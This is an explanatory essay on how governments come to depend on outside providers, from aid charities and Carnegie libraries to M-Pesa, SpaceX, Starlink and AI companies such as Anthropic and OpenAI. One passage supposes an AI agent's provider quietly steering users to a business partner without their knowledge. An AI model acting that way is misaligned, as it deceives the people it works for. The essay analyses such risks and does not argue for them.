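Coverage rose by an average of about 7 points across the 66 villages the charity entered, counting each village equally, so an official who saw only the overall figures would probably have been pleased. The official would have struggled to find out more, because Uganda kept no central record of where its health workers were. Without one, the government couldn't send replacements to the villages that had lost their workers, and the charity had no list of villages to avoid.

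The charity also seems to have affected schools, which had nothing to do with its work. In villages without a government health worker, the chance that the local school had opened at all in the past week fell by 5 percentage points, from 89%. The researchers had no data on teachers, but they suspect that some had taken part-time jobs with the charity. A health ministry evaluating the programme would have had no reason to check whether schools were open.

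The published version puts more weight on how many skilled people live nearby. Where there were enough of them, the charity hired a second person and added to the government's work. A simple ban on hiring government workers would prevent the damage in places with too few skilled people, but it would also force some people to keep working without pay. Deserranno and colleagues suggest that charities set pay with the local labour market in mind, and that governments and charities keep better records of who works where.

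Staff can also do less of the government's work without leaving their jobs. *Foreign Aid and the Performance of Bureaucrats* (Terry, 2026) summarises Maria Nagawa's research on officials in Uganda's central government. Donors deliver 78% of their aid to the country's public sector through separate projects, which pay officials allowances on top of their salaries. An extra $10,000 a year in allowances made an official 28 percentage points more likely to choose a project. Officials who got the project they wanted spent less time on their regular duties but stayed on the ministry's payroll, so payroll records would not reveal the change.

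Terry recommends sending more aid through the government's own budget, but this alone can't repair a ministry that a donor has drained for years. The United States has now agreed to send more aid this way in Uganda, but IGC (2026) warns that most of the money could go unused because the government struggles to spend what it already gets. Surveys there have found 40 to 50% of health workers absent from their posts. In Health Policy Watch's *We Are Going to Die*, health workers and patients say that HIV services and care after abortions have suffered as programmes move from charities into the public system.

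### Liberia's outsourced schools

The Ugandan charity worked alongside the government, but in 2016 Liberia's government put three companies and five charities in charge of 93 public schools. The schools stayed free, and the state kept the buildings and continued to employ the teachers. The providers were to receive $50 a year for each pupil, on top of the $50 the government already spent.

Romero, Sandefur and Sandholtz (2020), in *Outsourcing Education*, randomly assigned Liberian schools to the programme. After a year, pupils in programme schools scored 0.18 standard deviations higher in English and mathematics, which is about as much as pupils in ordinary Liberian schools progress in a little over half a year. An earlier version, *Outsourcing Service Delivery in a Fragile State* (2018), also reports that spot checks found 60% of teachers present in programme schools, compared with 40%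 in other schools.

The gains then stalled. *Beyond Short-Term Learning Gains* (Romero and Sandefur, 2022) found an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations after three years, with pupils reading about 15 words a minute instead of 11. Teachers hit pupils a little less often. But the programme raised the dropout rate by 3.3 percentage points, from 15%, and didn't reduce sexual abuse.

It also cost far more than planned. Providers spent about $300 extra per pupil in the first year, much of it from donors, and $119 extra in the third. The trial therefore compared well-funded private management with poorly funded public management. Romero and colleagues estimate that money and better management contributed about equally, but they are less certain of this than of their main result.

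Romero and colleagues didn't measure whether the education ministry's abilities changed, but its dealings with the providers offer some evidence. The largest provider, Bridge International Academies, skipped the competitive tender and negotiated its own agreement. Other providers agreed in writing to limits on removing teachers, while Bridge had only a spoken understanding. The researchers found that Bridge removed 74% of the teachers from its schools and sent away pupils from crowded classes. The teachers went to other public schools or kept drawing their pay without working. Some of the improvement in Bridge's schools may therefore have come at the expense of schools that no provider ran.

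Romero and colleagues suggested that a weak state might find it easier to learn to manage contractors than to run schools. That is plausible, but Liberia needed outside help even to write the contracts. After three years, Romero and Sandefur found that the government had little capacity to reward or punish providers that outside philanthropies paid directly. They also reported that the government had handed schools to one charity despite knowing about widespread sexual abuse in that charity's own schools.

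Still, Liberia's government didn't have much capacity to lose. In 2014, only 38% of primary-age children were in primary school, and foreign donors spent almost as much on basic education as the government did. If the ministry had turned the providers away, it would have kept its independence but still had very few working schools.

### Gangs in Medellín

Medellín, Colombia's second-largest city, is a hard case for the theory that private providers merely fill gaps left by the state. If the theory is right, the state should be able to push them out by coming back. The city collects plenty of tax and has about as many police per resident as Los Angeles. Yet around 350 small gangs, known as combos, sell drugs there and also break up fights, collect debts and punish thieves. Many charge a weekly fee, typically about a dollar for a household.

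For *Gang rule* (2024), Blattman, Duncan and colleagues surveyed nearly 7,000 residents and businesses in the city's low- and middle-income neighbourhoods. In 31% of these neighbourhoods, people said the combo responded to disputes and disorder more than the state did. Only 46% of respondents agreed that their neighbourhood would be better off without the gang. Some feared what would happen if nobody replaced it.

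The city redrew its internal boundaries in 1987, which left some blocks closer to the police and the offices that settle disputes, and neighbouring blocks farther away. Over the next three decades, it nearly tripled the number of police per resident. Residents of blocks that ended up 400 metres closer reported 23% more gang rule. If the state and the gangs were simply competing for the same customers, those blocks should have had less gang rule.

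The effect seems to have come mostly from neighbourhoods near profitable drug markets. Gang leaders explained that police had less reason to visit when the streets were quiet, so keeping order protected their drug sales. A legal company may also run a public service cheaply to protect a more profitable business. If so, it might respond to public competition by offering even more, rather than withdrawing as a government might expect. The comparison is limited because about half of the respondents expected threats or assaults if someone refused to pay a combo.

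*State-Building in the City* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a large increase in civilian services could improve residents' opinion of the state and reduce the gangs' role. For 20 months from April 2018, Medellín gave 40 small areas about 60 times the usual number of street-level staff, along with festivals, public meetings and a task force to fix local problems. On average, residents barely noticed the increase, and their opinion of the state relative to the gangs hardly changed.

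The average combined different results from different areas. Where the state had initially been relatively strong, its perceived legitimacy among residents rose by about 10%, and reported crimes and emergency calls about fights and disorder fell by 40%. Where the gang had been stronger, nothing improved, apparently because city officials were less likely to keep their promises there.

This was a single experiment in 80 areas, 40 of which got no extra services, so the split could be misleading. But if it is real, a state that withdraws from a place has to rebuild more than the skills its staff lose through disuse. Its officials may also find it hardest to deliver where residents have the least reason to believe them.

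### Who gets the credit?

Some critics worry that people who rely on a charity's clinic will see no point in paying taxes or making demands on the government. Surveys give this worry limited support. In *Foreign Aid and Government Legitimacy*, Dietrich and Winters described an HIV/AIDS programme to people in India. Telling some of them that foreigners had funded it made no clear difference to their opinion of their government. *Does information about foreign aid change how people view their own government?*, a later AidData summary of several surveys by Dietrich and Winters, reports some evidence that such information may improve people's attitudes. Audrey Sacks also found, in opinion surveys from many African countries, that outside help tended to go with more acceptance of the government's authority.

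The effect on the state may depend on whether outsiders only pay for a service or also run it. Baldwin and Winters (2020), in *How Do Different Forms of Foreign Aid Affect Government Legitimacy?*, gave Ugandans varying amounts of information about local projects. Information about aid that went through the government had little effect. But people rated the government's performance lower when they learned that donors had given the money to charities. They were also less willing to pay fees to the government or give to community funds when a charity had carried out the project. These experiments measured reactions to information, which may differ from reactions to using a charity's clinic for twenty years.

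A government can be popular without being capable. *The Political Economy of NGO Service Provision* (2022) describes a worry that charities prop up bad governments, which get credit for services they didn't provide. If that happens, a health minister's approval rating could rise in the same year that the ministry loses its nurses.

Other charities have strengthened the state. TASO, a Ugandan organisation, supported government health workers and hospitals in treating HIV instead of hiring the workers away. *Are service-delivery NGOs building state capacity in the global South?* found that this made the bureaucracy more capable and more legitimate in the areas where TASO worked. The political scientist Jennifer Brass reached a similar conclusion about Kenya, where she found that charities and officials increasingly planned and delivered services together. TASO and the charity that hired away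 village health workers both treated poor Ugandans, so neither the country nor the kind of service can explain why only TASO strengthened the government.

### Carnegie's libraries

The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie paid for nearly 1,700 public libraries in the United States, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York. A town that wanted one had to show that it needed a library, provide the land, let everyone use the library for free, and spend the equivalent of 10% of the grant on it every year. The typical grant was about $2 per resident, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Carnegie Libraries*. A town of 5,000 people would therefore get $10,000 for a building and have to spend $1,000 a year, or 20 cents per resident, which would add up to as much as Carnegie's grant after ten years.

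Carnegie could easily have paid the running costs too. He refused because he thought that "an endowed institution is liable to become the prey of a clique", as the New England Historical Society quotes him, and that the public would lose interest in it. His condition that towns cover these costs forced them to build some capacity of their own. In Oregon, most communities had to set up tax support to meet it, according to the Oregon Encyclopedia. Jay County Public Library's *The Carnegie Connection* (2015) counts 637 American public libraries with at least 3,000 books in 1898, and 3,500 public libraries by 1919. Carnegie's gifts had paid for half of those 3,500.

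According to Wikipedia's *Carnegie library*, some of Carnegie's earliest libraries, in the Pennsylvania towns of Braddock, Homestead and Duquesne, belonged instead to Carnegie Steel, which maintained them and even delivered the coal to heat them. Readers there may have been just as happy, but if the company had lost interest, they would have had no library budget and no claim to the building.

Towns could also refuse, and *Andrew Carnegie Built 1,700 Public Libraries* (Price, 2018) cites a *Washington Post* report that some did. Refusing was fairly easy because a town can manage without a library, but not without ambulances. The towns that applied also already wanted libraries and had residents they could tax, so the same condition might achieve much less elsewhere.

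The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, has had nearly the opposite arrangement. Its member states pay fixed dues, but by the early 2020s these covered less than a fifth of its budget. Most of the rest came from voluntary gifts, which donors usually reserved for purposes they chose. The Gates Foundation has for years been one of the largest donors, and much of its money has gone towards eradicating polio, a cause few people would object to. But an agency that depends on such gifts finds it harder to pay for work that no donor has picked, and its members have less reason to pay for what a foundation already covers.

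In 2022 the WHO's member states agreed to raise their dues in stages to cover half of its core budget by 2030–31. This would make the WHO less dependent on donors but not necessarily more secure, because public money can disappear as suddenly as private money. The United States, long its biggest funder, announced in January 2025 that it would leave.

Caplan and Mateen, in *Global health suffers when corporate AI sovereigns reign*, fear that gifts of AI will create a deeper dependence. They discuss Horizon 1000, an initiative to bring AI into health care in Rwanda. A health system that uses such AI relies on chips, data centres and models that it doesn't control and couldn't reproduce. They think the risks are greater when the companies that stand to benefit pay the initial costs. They provide no measurements, and a clinic without a doctor may still be much better off with the AI. But a country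 could learn from Carnegie's towns and insist on paying a share of the running costs from the first year, while it can still decide that the service isn't worth the price.

### Which terms build public capacity?

The most important term is probably who employs the people who know how to do the work. TASO left government health workers in their jobs and helped them do those jobs better. If Larkford's provider had supplied only the dispatch software and trained the city's own dispatchers to use it, the city would have saved less money, but it could have replaced the provider much sooner.

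It also matters whether the government pays, because a provider has less reason to listen to a ministry if its money comes from somewhere else. Outside donors can fix this by sending their payments through the ministry and letting it withhold them for bad work. That only helps if the ministry can judge the work, so a donor that wants to strengthen the state should pay for inspectors as well as teachers.

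Some agreements now include a gradual handover to the government. allAfrica's *Liberia* reported in August 2026 that Liberia and the World Food Programme, the United Nations' food aid agency, had agreed to extend school meals until 2028, with the government expected to take on more of the planning, financing and delivery. Setting a date doesn't ensure that a ministry has the cooks or budget it needs, so the donor should check along the way that the government is doing more of the work.

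These terms can do harm if a donor applies them everywhere. If the charity in Uganda had demanded what Carnegie did, the villages without a health worker might have stayed without one, and more babies would have died. In those villages it made sense to provide the care first and build up the government's role later. Where a government worker was already visiting families, the charity could have started by finding out who she was.

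## When does reliance on a platform become dependence?

A whole country can come to rely on a digital platform without anyone deciding that it should, because people join one at a time and each new user tends to make the service more useful to everyone else. A town council that paid for a Carnegie library every year had a regular reason to ask whether it was worth the money, but digital platforms seldom prompt that question. People can still rely on a service without depending on any one provider. In a city with six taxi firms, they may take taxis everywhere and hardly notice when one firm closes.

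### Kenya's mobile money

M-Pesa lets people keep money on a mobile phone and send it by text message. It grew out of a £1 million British government grant to Vodafone, and Safaricom, Kenya's largest phone company, launched it in 2007. Its designers intended it for small loans, but customers mostly wanted to send money to each other. Within ten years, at least one person in 96% of Kenyan households used mobile money. The country had 2,700 cash machines, but people could deposit or withdraw cash at 110,000 agents.

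*The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (Suri and Jack, *Science*, 2016) gives the best-known estimate of how mobile money affected poor people in Kenya. Between 2008 and 2010, some households gained several mobile money agents within a kilometre, while others nearby gained none. Suri and Jack compared their living standards in 2014. They estimated that mobile money had lifted at least 194,000 households, or 2% of Kenya's total, out of extreme poverty, and had led 185,000 women to take up business or retail as their main work. Households headed by women benefited most. Those that gained six agents nearby were about 9 percentage points less likely to be extremely poor than those that gained none.

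In *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?*, Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere reject Suri and Jack's estimate. They point out that almost 46% of small Kenyan businesses close within a year, and that new traders often take customers from existing ones. They also blame M-Pesa for making it easy to borrow and gamble. Their claim that the study had no control group is wrong, because the households that gained few or no agents served as one. They suspect that agents went where people were already better off, but Suri and Jack had found that earlier consumption didn't predict where agents would spread.

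The point about old traders is harder to answer. Suri and Jack compared households within the same local area, so if a woman near an agent opened a stall and took customers from a stall two kilometres away, her rival's loss would make her gain look bigger. The researchers also lost touch with 35% of the households outside Nairobi and dropped Nairobi from the analysis, so the national figure is based on about 1,600 households. Mobile money probably did help many poor Kenyans, but the 194,000 estimate is much rougher than its fame suggests. It also measures the benefit of having mobile money, not the benefit of having one company run nearly all of it.

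*Competition and Regulation of Mobile Money Platforms in Africa* (Paelo, 2025) describes how Safaricom used its position. The company barred its agents from working for rivals. For some years it charged about two and a half times as much to send money to another network as to another M-Pesa user. Banks needed Safaricom's text menus to reach customers with basic phones, and Safaricom charged one to ten shillings each time someone opened a menu.

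Kenya's regulators dealt with all three, though slowly. Agents became free to work for rivals in 2014. The Competition Authority said it had ordered this, according to Business Daily Africa, while Safaricom called it "a strategic decision" of its own in ITWeb Africa's *Safaricom finally agrees to open up M-Pesa agent network*. Safaricom faced a complaint from its rival Airtel at the time, so the decision may not have been entirely voluntary. The authority also negotiated the menu charge down to one shilling. According to ITWeb Africa's *Airtel loses bid to force Safaricom to cut M-Pesa fees*, the authority said it had no jurisdiction over the fees for sending money across networks. The difference in fees ended only after the central bank regulated it.

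A new competitor, Equity Bank, also put pressure on Safaricom's prices. Uganda had no competition authority, and Airtel raised its prices there to match the market leader's when it bought a smaller rival in 2013.

Kenya can overrule Safaricom, but it can't do without the company's mobile money service, M-Pesa. In January 2026 the central bank's governor told MPs that a failure would "significantly impair the real economy" and that no alternative could match M-Pesa's reach, according to TechCabal's *If M-Pesa fails, Kenya's financial system could wobble, central bank says*. People use the service to pay wages, school fees and taxes. In 2025 it handled more than four times Kenya's GDP, partly because the same shillings changed hands many times. A company can remain irreplaceable while losing market share. Safaricom's share of mobile money had fallen from 98% to 89% over six quarters, and it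 was still 89.1% in early 2026, according to the Communications Authority of Kenya's *Third Quarter Sector Statistics Report for the Financial Year 2025/2026* (2026).

Kenya's central bank wants to build a payment system open to every provider. According to TechCabal, Safaricom and the commercial banks say this would cost at least $200 million and take up to four years. They would rather improve Pesalink, which the banks own, so they have a motive to make the public alternative sound slow and expensive. But Pesalink still sends most payments between individuals through M-Pesa, so it wouldn't be much use if M-Pesa stopped working.

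Until June 2026 the Kenyan government also owned 35% of Safaricom. It then sold a 15% stake to the South African company Vodacom (2026), and a High Court petition about the sale was still pending when Eastleigh Voice published *Vodacom completes Safaricom acquisition deal delivering Sh244.5 billion to government*. Marcuzzi and Terzi suggest that governments could take small stakes in companies like SpaceX to get some oversight of them. A stake gives a government a voice, but the government also earns more when the company's customers have nowhere else to go. Kenya's central bank still seems willing to act against Safaricom's interests. Abuya (2026) reports in *Kenya's new payments bill could force banks to share customer data* that in September the bank proposed rules that would let it make payment providers share customer data with licensed competitors.

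### SpaceX and the United States

The cost of launching a kilogram into orbit fell from about $15,000 in the early 2000s to less than $4,000 by 2025, largely because SpaceX worked out how to land its boosters and fly them again. Reusing rockets saves money only if they fly often, and there weren't enough customers for that. SpaceX created its own demand by building Starlink, a satellite internet service that needs thousands of satellites. Marcuzzi and Terzi calculate that SpaceX's share of all the mass launched into orbit worldwide rose from under 10% in 2014 to close to 80% in 2025, and that its share of American launches by mass reached 94%.

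These shares overstate how much everyone else depends on SpaceX, because 72% of its launches in 2025 carried its own Starlink satellites. If those launches also carried 72% of the mass it launched, SpaceX carried about 53% of the world's non-Starlink cargo and 81% of America's. Starlink launches are unusually heavy, so the real figures are probably lower, but they are still very high for a service that armies and space agencies need.

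Marcuzzi and Terzi cite an estimate that SpaceX's competitors are about ten years behind, which fits what has happened since. SpaceX first landed an orbital booster in December 2015, and Blue Origin, its closest American rival in reusable rockets, first did so in November 2025.

NASA tried to avoid relying on one company to carry its astronauts. In 2014 it gave Boeing $4.2 billion and SpaceX $2.6 billion to develop separate capsules. SpaceX's Dragon began carrying crews in 2020. Boeing's Starliner first carried two astronauts in June 2024, but its thrusters malfunctioned. The astronauts came home in a Dragon the following March, and NASA still had no working second provider.

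In June 2025, President Trump quarrelled with Elon Musk and threatened to cancel his companies' government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would immediately start decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft, then withdrew the threat within hours. Marcuzzi and Terzi write that losing Dragon would effectively have cut the US government off from the International Space Station. That is slightly too strong, since American astronauts could still have flown on Russia's Soyuz, though depending on Russia would also have been a concern.

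The president couldn't easily carry out his threat either. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that most were vital to NASA and the Defense Department. But SpaceX also needed the government's money and launch licences. The two sides depended on each other, and the quarrel ended without either ending the relationship.

### Starlink and Ukraine

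Ukraine depended on SpaceX much more than SpaceX depended on Ukraine. As Russia invaded in February 2022, hackers disabled thousands of modems on another company's satellite network. Two days later, Ukraine's digital minister asked Elon Musk on Twitter for help. SpaceX switched on Starlink within hours, and terminals arrived within days. Soldiers used them to talk to each other and direct drones, and hospitals and towns used them when other networks failed. Nobody can reliably estimate what this was worth, but by 2025 Ukraine had around 50,000 terminals, and Poland was paying about $50 million a year towards the service.

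In September 2022, Ukraine sent sea drones to attack the Russian fleet in occupied Crimea, and Musk refused a request to turn on Starlink coverage there. He said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had cut off existing coverage, then corrected this to say it had never been on.

A second incident is more disputed. In July 2025, Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the order, that Musk had also told staff to cut Starlink coverage in parts of southern and eastern Ukraine in September 2022, while Ukrainian troops were advancing. At least a hundred terminals reportedly lost service. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

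Musk had defensible reasons for refusing to provide Starlink coverage over Crimea. A company may reasonably decline to take part in an attack, and American sanctions applied to the territory. But Ukraine couldn't appeal the decision or switch to another provider. Even in April 2025, the European operator Eutelsat had fewer than 1,000 terminals in the country. When Poland's foreign minister suggested that Europe might need another supplier, Musk replied that "there is no substitute for Starlink", which was roughly true.

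In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine. Part of the service no longer depended on Musk's goodwill, but Ukraine became more dependent on Washington. Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink if Ukraine didn't agree to a deal over its minerals. Musk denied the report.

### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. American companies that provide services to someone under sanctions risk heavy penalties. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

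Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. The two claims can both be true, because one concerns a single user and the other the whole institution. Microsoft did not make clear who had disconnected him. When the United States sanctioned four of the court's judges in June, their accounts stayed open, and Microsoft told the *New York Times* that it had changed its policies.

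The court was a tiny customer, with about 1,800 workstations. It presumably chose Microsoft's software for the same reasons most offices do, and nobody had measured how much it benefited. But the prosecutor's system for receiving and sorting evidence also ran on Microsoft's cloud, so losing all of the company's services would have been far worse than losing one mailbox.

In late October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. Its registrar admitted that the change would be expensive and inconvenient at first. The court could choose a replacement in under six months because other organisations had already built one. Moving an evidence archive would probably take longer.

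Changing supplier doesn't lift the sanctions, which also affect banks and other services. The European Union has a law that can forbid European companies from complying with foreign sanctions, but in 2025 it didn't extend that law to the sanctions on the court. Microsoft promised in April 2025 to fight in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, but it would still have to obey the order if it lost.

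### India says no

In 2015 Facebook began letting Indians use a small selection of websites without paying for data, through the phone company Reliance Communications. The selection included news, health advice and Facebook itself, and Facebook later named the service Free Basics. Mark Zuckerberg wrote that half of the people who first came online this way were paying for the full internet within 30 days. That was Facebook's own figure, and it doesn't show how many would have started paying anyway.

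Any website could apply to be included, but Facebook set the technical rules and approved the applications. Critics worried that for poor people the internet would consist only of what Facebook let in. A small Indian company that wanted to compete with Facebook would have had to ask Facebook for access to those customers.

Facebook's power was clearest when India's telecoms regulator consulted the public on whether phone companies could charge different prices for different websites. Facebook showed its Indian users a ready-made message supporting Free Basics, and about 1.9 million of the 2.4 million responses came from this campaign. Most of them didn't answer the regulator's questions. The regulator complained that Facebook was turning the consultation into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll". In February 2016 it banned phone companies from charging different prices according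 to content, and Facebook withdrew Free Basics from India within days.

The refusal took the service away from perhaps a million people. Their loss turned out to be small, mainly because a new phone company, Jio, began giving away data in September 2016, which the regulator hadn't arranged. Jio signed up 100 million customers in under six months, and the price of mobile data fell by more than 90% over the next few years. Without Jio, some poor Indians would have waited much longer to get online at all. The refusal also didn't keep India free of large providers. Jio became the country's biggest phone company, and Facebook bought almost 10% of its parent in 2020.

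India took a different approach to payments. In 2016 the National Payments Corporation of India, a non-profit owned by banks and supervised by the central bank, launched the Unified Payments Interface (UPI). It lets a customer of any bank pay a customer of any other, using any approved app. By August 2025 UPI handled 20 billion payments a month. Two private apps, PhonePe and Google Pay, carried more than 80%, close to Safaricom's share of mobile money in Kenya. The payments corporation announced a 30% cap on each app's share of payments in 2020 but kept postponing it, presumably because it didn't want to turn customers away from apps they liked.

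Regulators can overrule a large provider more easily when its customers can switch, as India's central bank did in 2024. That January, it ordered the bank behind Paytm, the country's third-largest payment app, to stop taking deposits because the bank had repeatedly broken the rules. By the time the order took full effect in mid-March, Paytm had arranged for four other banks to handle the app's payments. Unhappy customers could also move to a rival app in minutes. Indians made more payments through UPI, the country's instant payment system, that March than they had in January.

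UPI itself is harder to replace, and when it went down several times in the spring of 2025, people across India couldn't pay. India therefore depends on UPI, but its central bank can give orders to the body that runs it. Kenya's central bank hopes to build something similar with Indian help, according to Techweez's *CBK's New Fast Payment System Plan Could Rival M-Pesa* (2025). TechCabal's *Pesalink wants to be Kenya's "digital payments rail"* (2025) explains that Kenya has so far not required everyone to use a single national network.

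### Size and replacement time

Size is easy to count, and many laws on large platforms start from it, but it doesn't sort these cases well.

| Service | Size | Time to replace it | What the public side could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Pesa in Kenya | 89% of mobile money | Up to four years, according to Safaricom and the banks | Change its terms, but not do without it |
| SpaceX in the United States | 94% of mass launched | Probably years for much of the work | Regulate it, but not cancel most contracts |
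| Starlink in Ukraine | About 50,000 terminals | No equivalent available in 2025 | Ask, or get an ally to pay |
| Microsoft at the court | About 1,800 workstations | Under six months to choose new office software, longer to install it | Leave, but not overrule US sanctions |
| Free Basics in India | Perhaps a million users | Little to replace | Refuse it |
| Paytm's bank in India | Behind the third-largest payment app | About six weeks | Stop its deposits |

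User numbers, market share and popularity don't help much in telling dependence from ordinary reliance. Ukraine had far fewer Starlink terminals than Paytm had customers, yet Ukraine could only ask SpaceX to reconsider, while India could restrict Paytm's bank. PhonePe and Google Pay together are about as dominant in India as M-Pesa is in Kenya, but an Indian who loses one app can install another the same day. Popularity doesn't separate these cases, since Kenyans like M-Pesa and Indians like their payment apps. Facebook could also produce 1.9 million messages supporting a service that India dropped without much trouble.

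Free Basics is the weakest part of this comparison because India rejected it early. If it had run for ten years and 200 million people had known no other internet, rejecting it would have been much harder. Size might have mattered then, because it would have made Free Basics slower to replace. Jio grew much larger than Free Basics ever was, but its customers could still take their phone numbers to another company.

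Much like Britain with Airwave, Kenya can overrule its provider but can't replace it. The court, by contrast, could leave Microsoft but had no authority over the sanctions. Even with that authority, Kenya would find it hard to use a regulator's strongest penalty. Its central bank could order M-Pesa to stop taking deposits, as India's did with Paytm's bank, but Safaricom knows that the country couldn't go without M-Pesa for a week.

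## How far have AI companies gone down this path?

M-Pesa took about ten years to reach nearly every household in Kenya. Four years after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, more than a billion people use AI. M-Pesa mainly moves money, but a single AI model can draft a law, explain a rash and write software for a tax office. OpenAI's main competitors are Google and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

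### What people get

AI prices have been falling quickly, so customers who are happy with last year's abilities can now buy them for much less.

People used to ask AI for advice and act on it themselves, but AI agents can act for them. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, for example, are personal agents that act through their users' accounts.

An agent could give its provider a new kind of influence. A search for car insurance returns a list, but a user who tells an agent to renew her insurance may see only the result. If 10 million people did this and the provider steered one in twenty of them to a business partner, the partner would gain 500,000 customers, none of whom could tell from their own policies that anything was wrong. For now, a user can disconnect her accounts and try another company's agent, though the new one would have to learn her habits.

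### Who issues the hurricane forecast?

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a hurricane model that has predicted storms' paths more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. That accuracy matters a lot to a city deciding whether to evacuate its hospitals.

Google's role in storm forecasting is close to benign scale. The Center still issues the forecast. Its forecasters have used AI models since June 2025, and they compare DeepMind's with several others, including models that public agencies run. If Google withdrew its model, forecasts would probably get worse, but the next one would still come out on time. Google also needs the public agencies, because its model was trained on their records and relies on their satellites and aircraft for a storm's current position.

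That could change. If the model is nearly always right, a forecaster who overrules it will nearly always be wrong, and forecasters may eventually stop overruling it. A budget office could then reasonably question whether to keep employing them. If their jobs were cut, the Center would still put its name on each forecast, but it would have lost the people who could make one without Google.

Public climate services turn climate data into advice, for example for a city planning its flood defences. They already depend on private companies for part of this work. Larosa, Calmanti and colleagues (2026), in *Perils and opportunities of AI for public climate services*, explain that in Europe public bodies still produce the basic data, often on their own computers, but private companies do most of the work of tailoring it to users. These companies often rent AI models from other companies and run them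 on Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud. Larosa and colleagues point out that no public authority owns or audits this last part of the chain, or can guarantee that it will keep running.

Four assessors agreed on the risk scores, which is a reasonable way to set priorities but can't establish how likely a failure is. A city that lost its adviser could still hire another, as long as the basic data stayed public.

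### A dollar for the government

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to US federal agencies for a dollar for the first year. Google soon offered its own for 47 cents per agency, and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, offered its chatbot Grok for 42 cents for eighteen months.

An agency could try all four for less than three dollars, which is a good way to avoid depending on one. But an agency that pays a dollar has little reason to hold a proper tender, so it may never ask how it would get its data out. As with Larkford's first contract, the low price matters less than what the agency gives up while the price is low, because an agency that keeps its translators can leave when the price rises.

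Governments have also signed broader partnerships. In May 2025, OpenAI started OpenAI for Countries, a programme that helps governments build data centres and adapt ChatGPT to local needs. Britain signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that year to explore using AI in public services, and Estonia announced a programme to bring AI tools to about 20,000 secondary-school pupils, with OpenAI as a partner. These announcements don't show whether a ministry could now manage without its partner.

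Governments often still use AI only in limited ways. Nextgov reported in July 2026 that the Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, had almost 1.7 million users. But in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said he could do in 20 minutes at home with Claude what took four hours on government systems. The government platform couldn't read his inbox or let him build agents. An agency could give up a tool like that fairly easily.

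### Nineteen days without Fable

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

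The government was worried about hacking. Tom's Hardware reported that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software weaknesses and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

The government kept its letter secret, but Bloomberg published it four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether the order fitted export law at all. If someone in Paris types a question and reads the answer, it isn't obvious that the company has exported anything. Anthropic obeyed the order without waiting for a court to settle this.

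Anthropic then trained a filter to block the technique Amazon's researchers had found, and a government centre for AI standards reviewed it. On June 26 the government let selected government organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic had also committed to work with the government on standards for testing models' security. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce". *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its latest model to vetted partners.

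Within the United States, this was a case of state power over a company. With a single letter, the government cut off worldwide access to a product, and the company had to satisfy officials before it could sell it again. This was easier for the government partly because the models were so new that few essential services could have come to rely on them. It might have hesitated if, for example, ambulance dispatch in fifty cities had run on Fable 5.

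People in other countries had no say in the decision. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and that their contracts gave them no remedy. They conclude that access to the best models is now a privilege that the country producing them can withdraw within days. A British ministry that used Fable 5 may have considered whether it could trust Anthropic, but it also depended on the US Commerce Department. The International Criminal Court learned that relying on Microsoft similarly made it dependent on the US government.

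The order named only two models, so most users could presumably go back to an older version of Claude or switch to a competitor. The episode proved that a government can cut off access, but it was too short and narrow to show how much harm a longer cutoff would do.

### The Pentagon's only model

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, started earlier and lasted much longer. The two had a contract worth up to $200 million, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The military also used Claude in Maven, a system from the software company Palantir for sorting and analysing intelligence. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later admitted to reporters that the department had been "solely reliant on one model" and called this a mistake, as Vincent reported.

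Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In a memo on January 9, 2026, the Pentagon ordered officials to add the words "any lawful use" to all AI contracts within 180 days, according to AEI, an American think tank. When talks broke down, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to cancel the contract, to declare Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, or to compel it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act. The last two threats are hard to reconcile, because declaring Anthropic a risk implies that Claude is too dangerous for the military to use, while compelling it to cooperate implies that the military needs Claude.

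Anthropic refused again on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. According to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026), Hegseth said the military would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, and allowed six months to switch to another provider. The formal letter that followed was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), said it affected only customers who used Claude directly in their Pentagon contracts.

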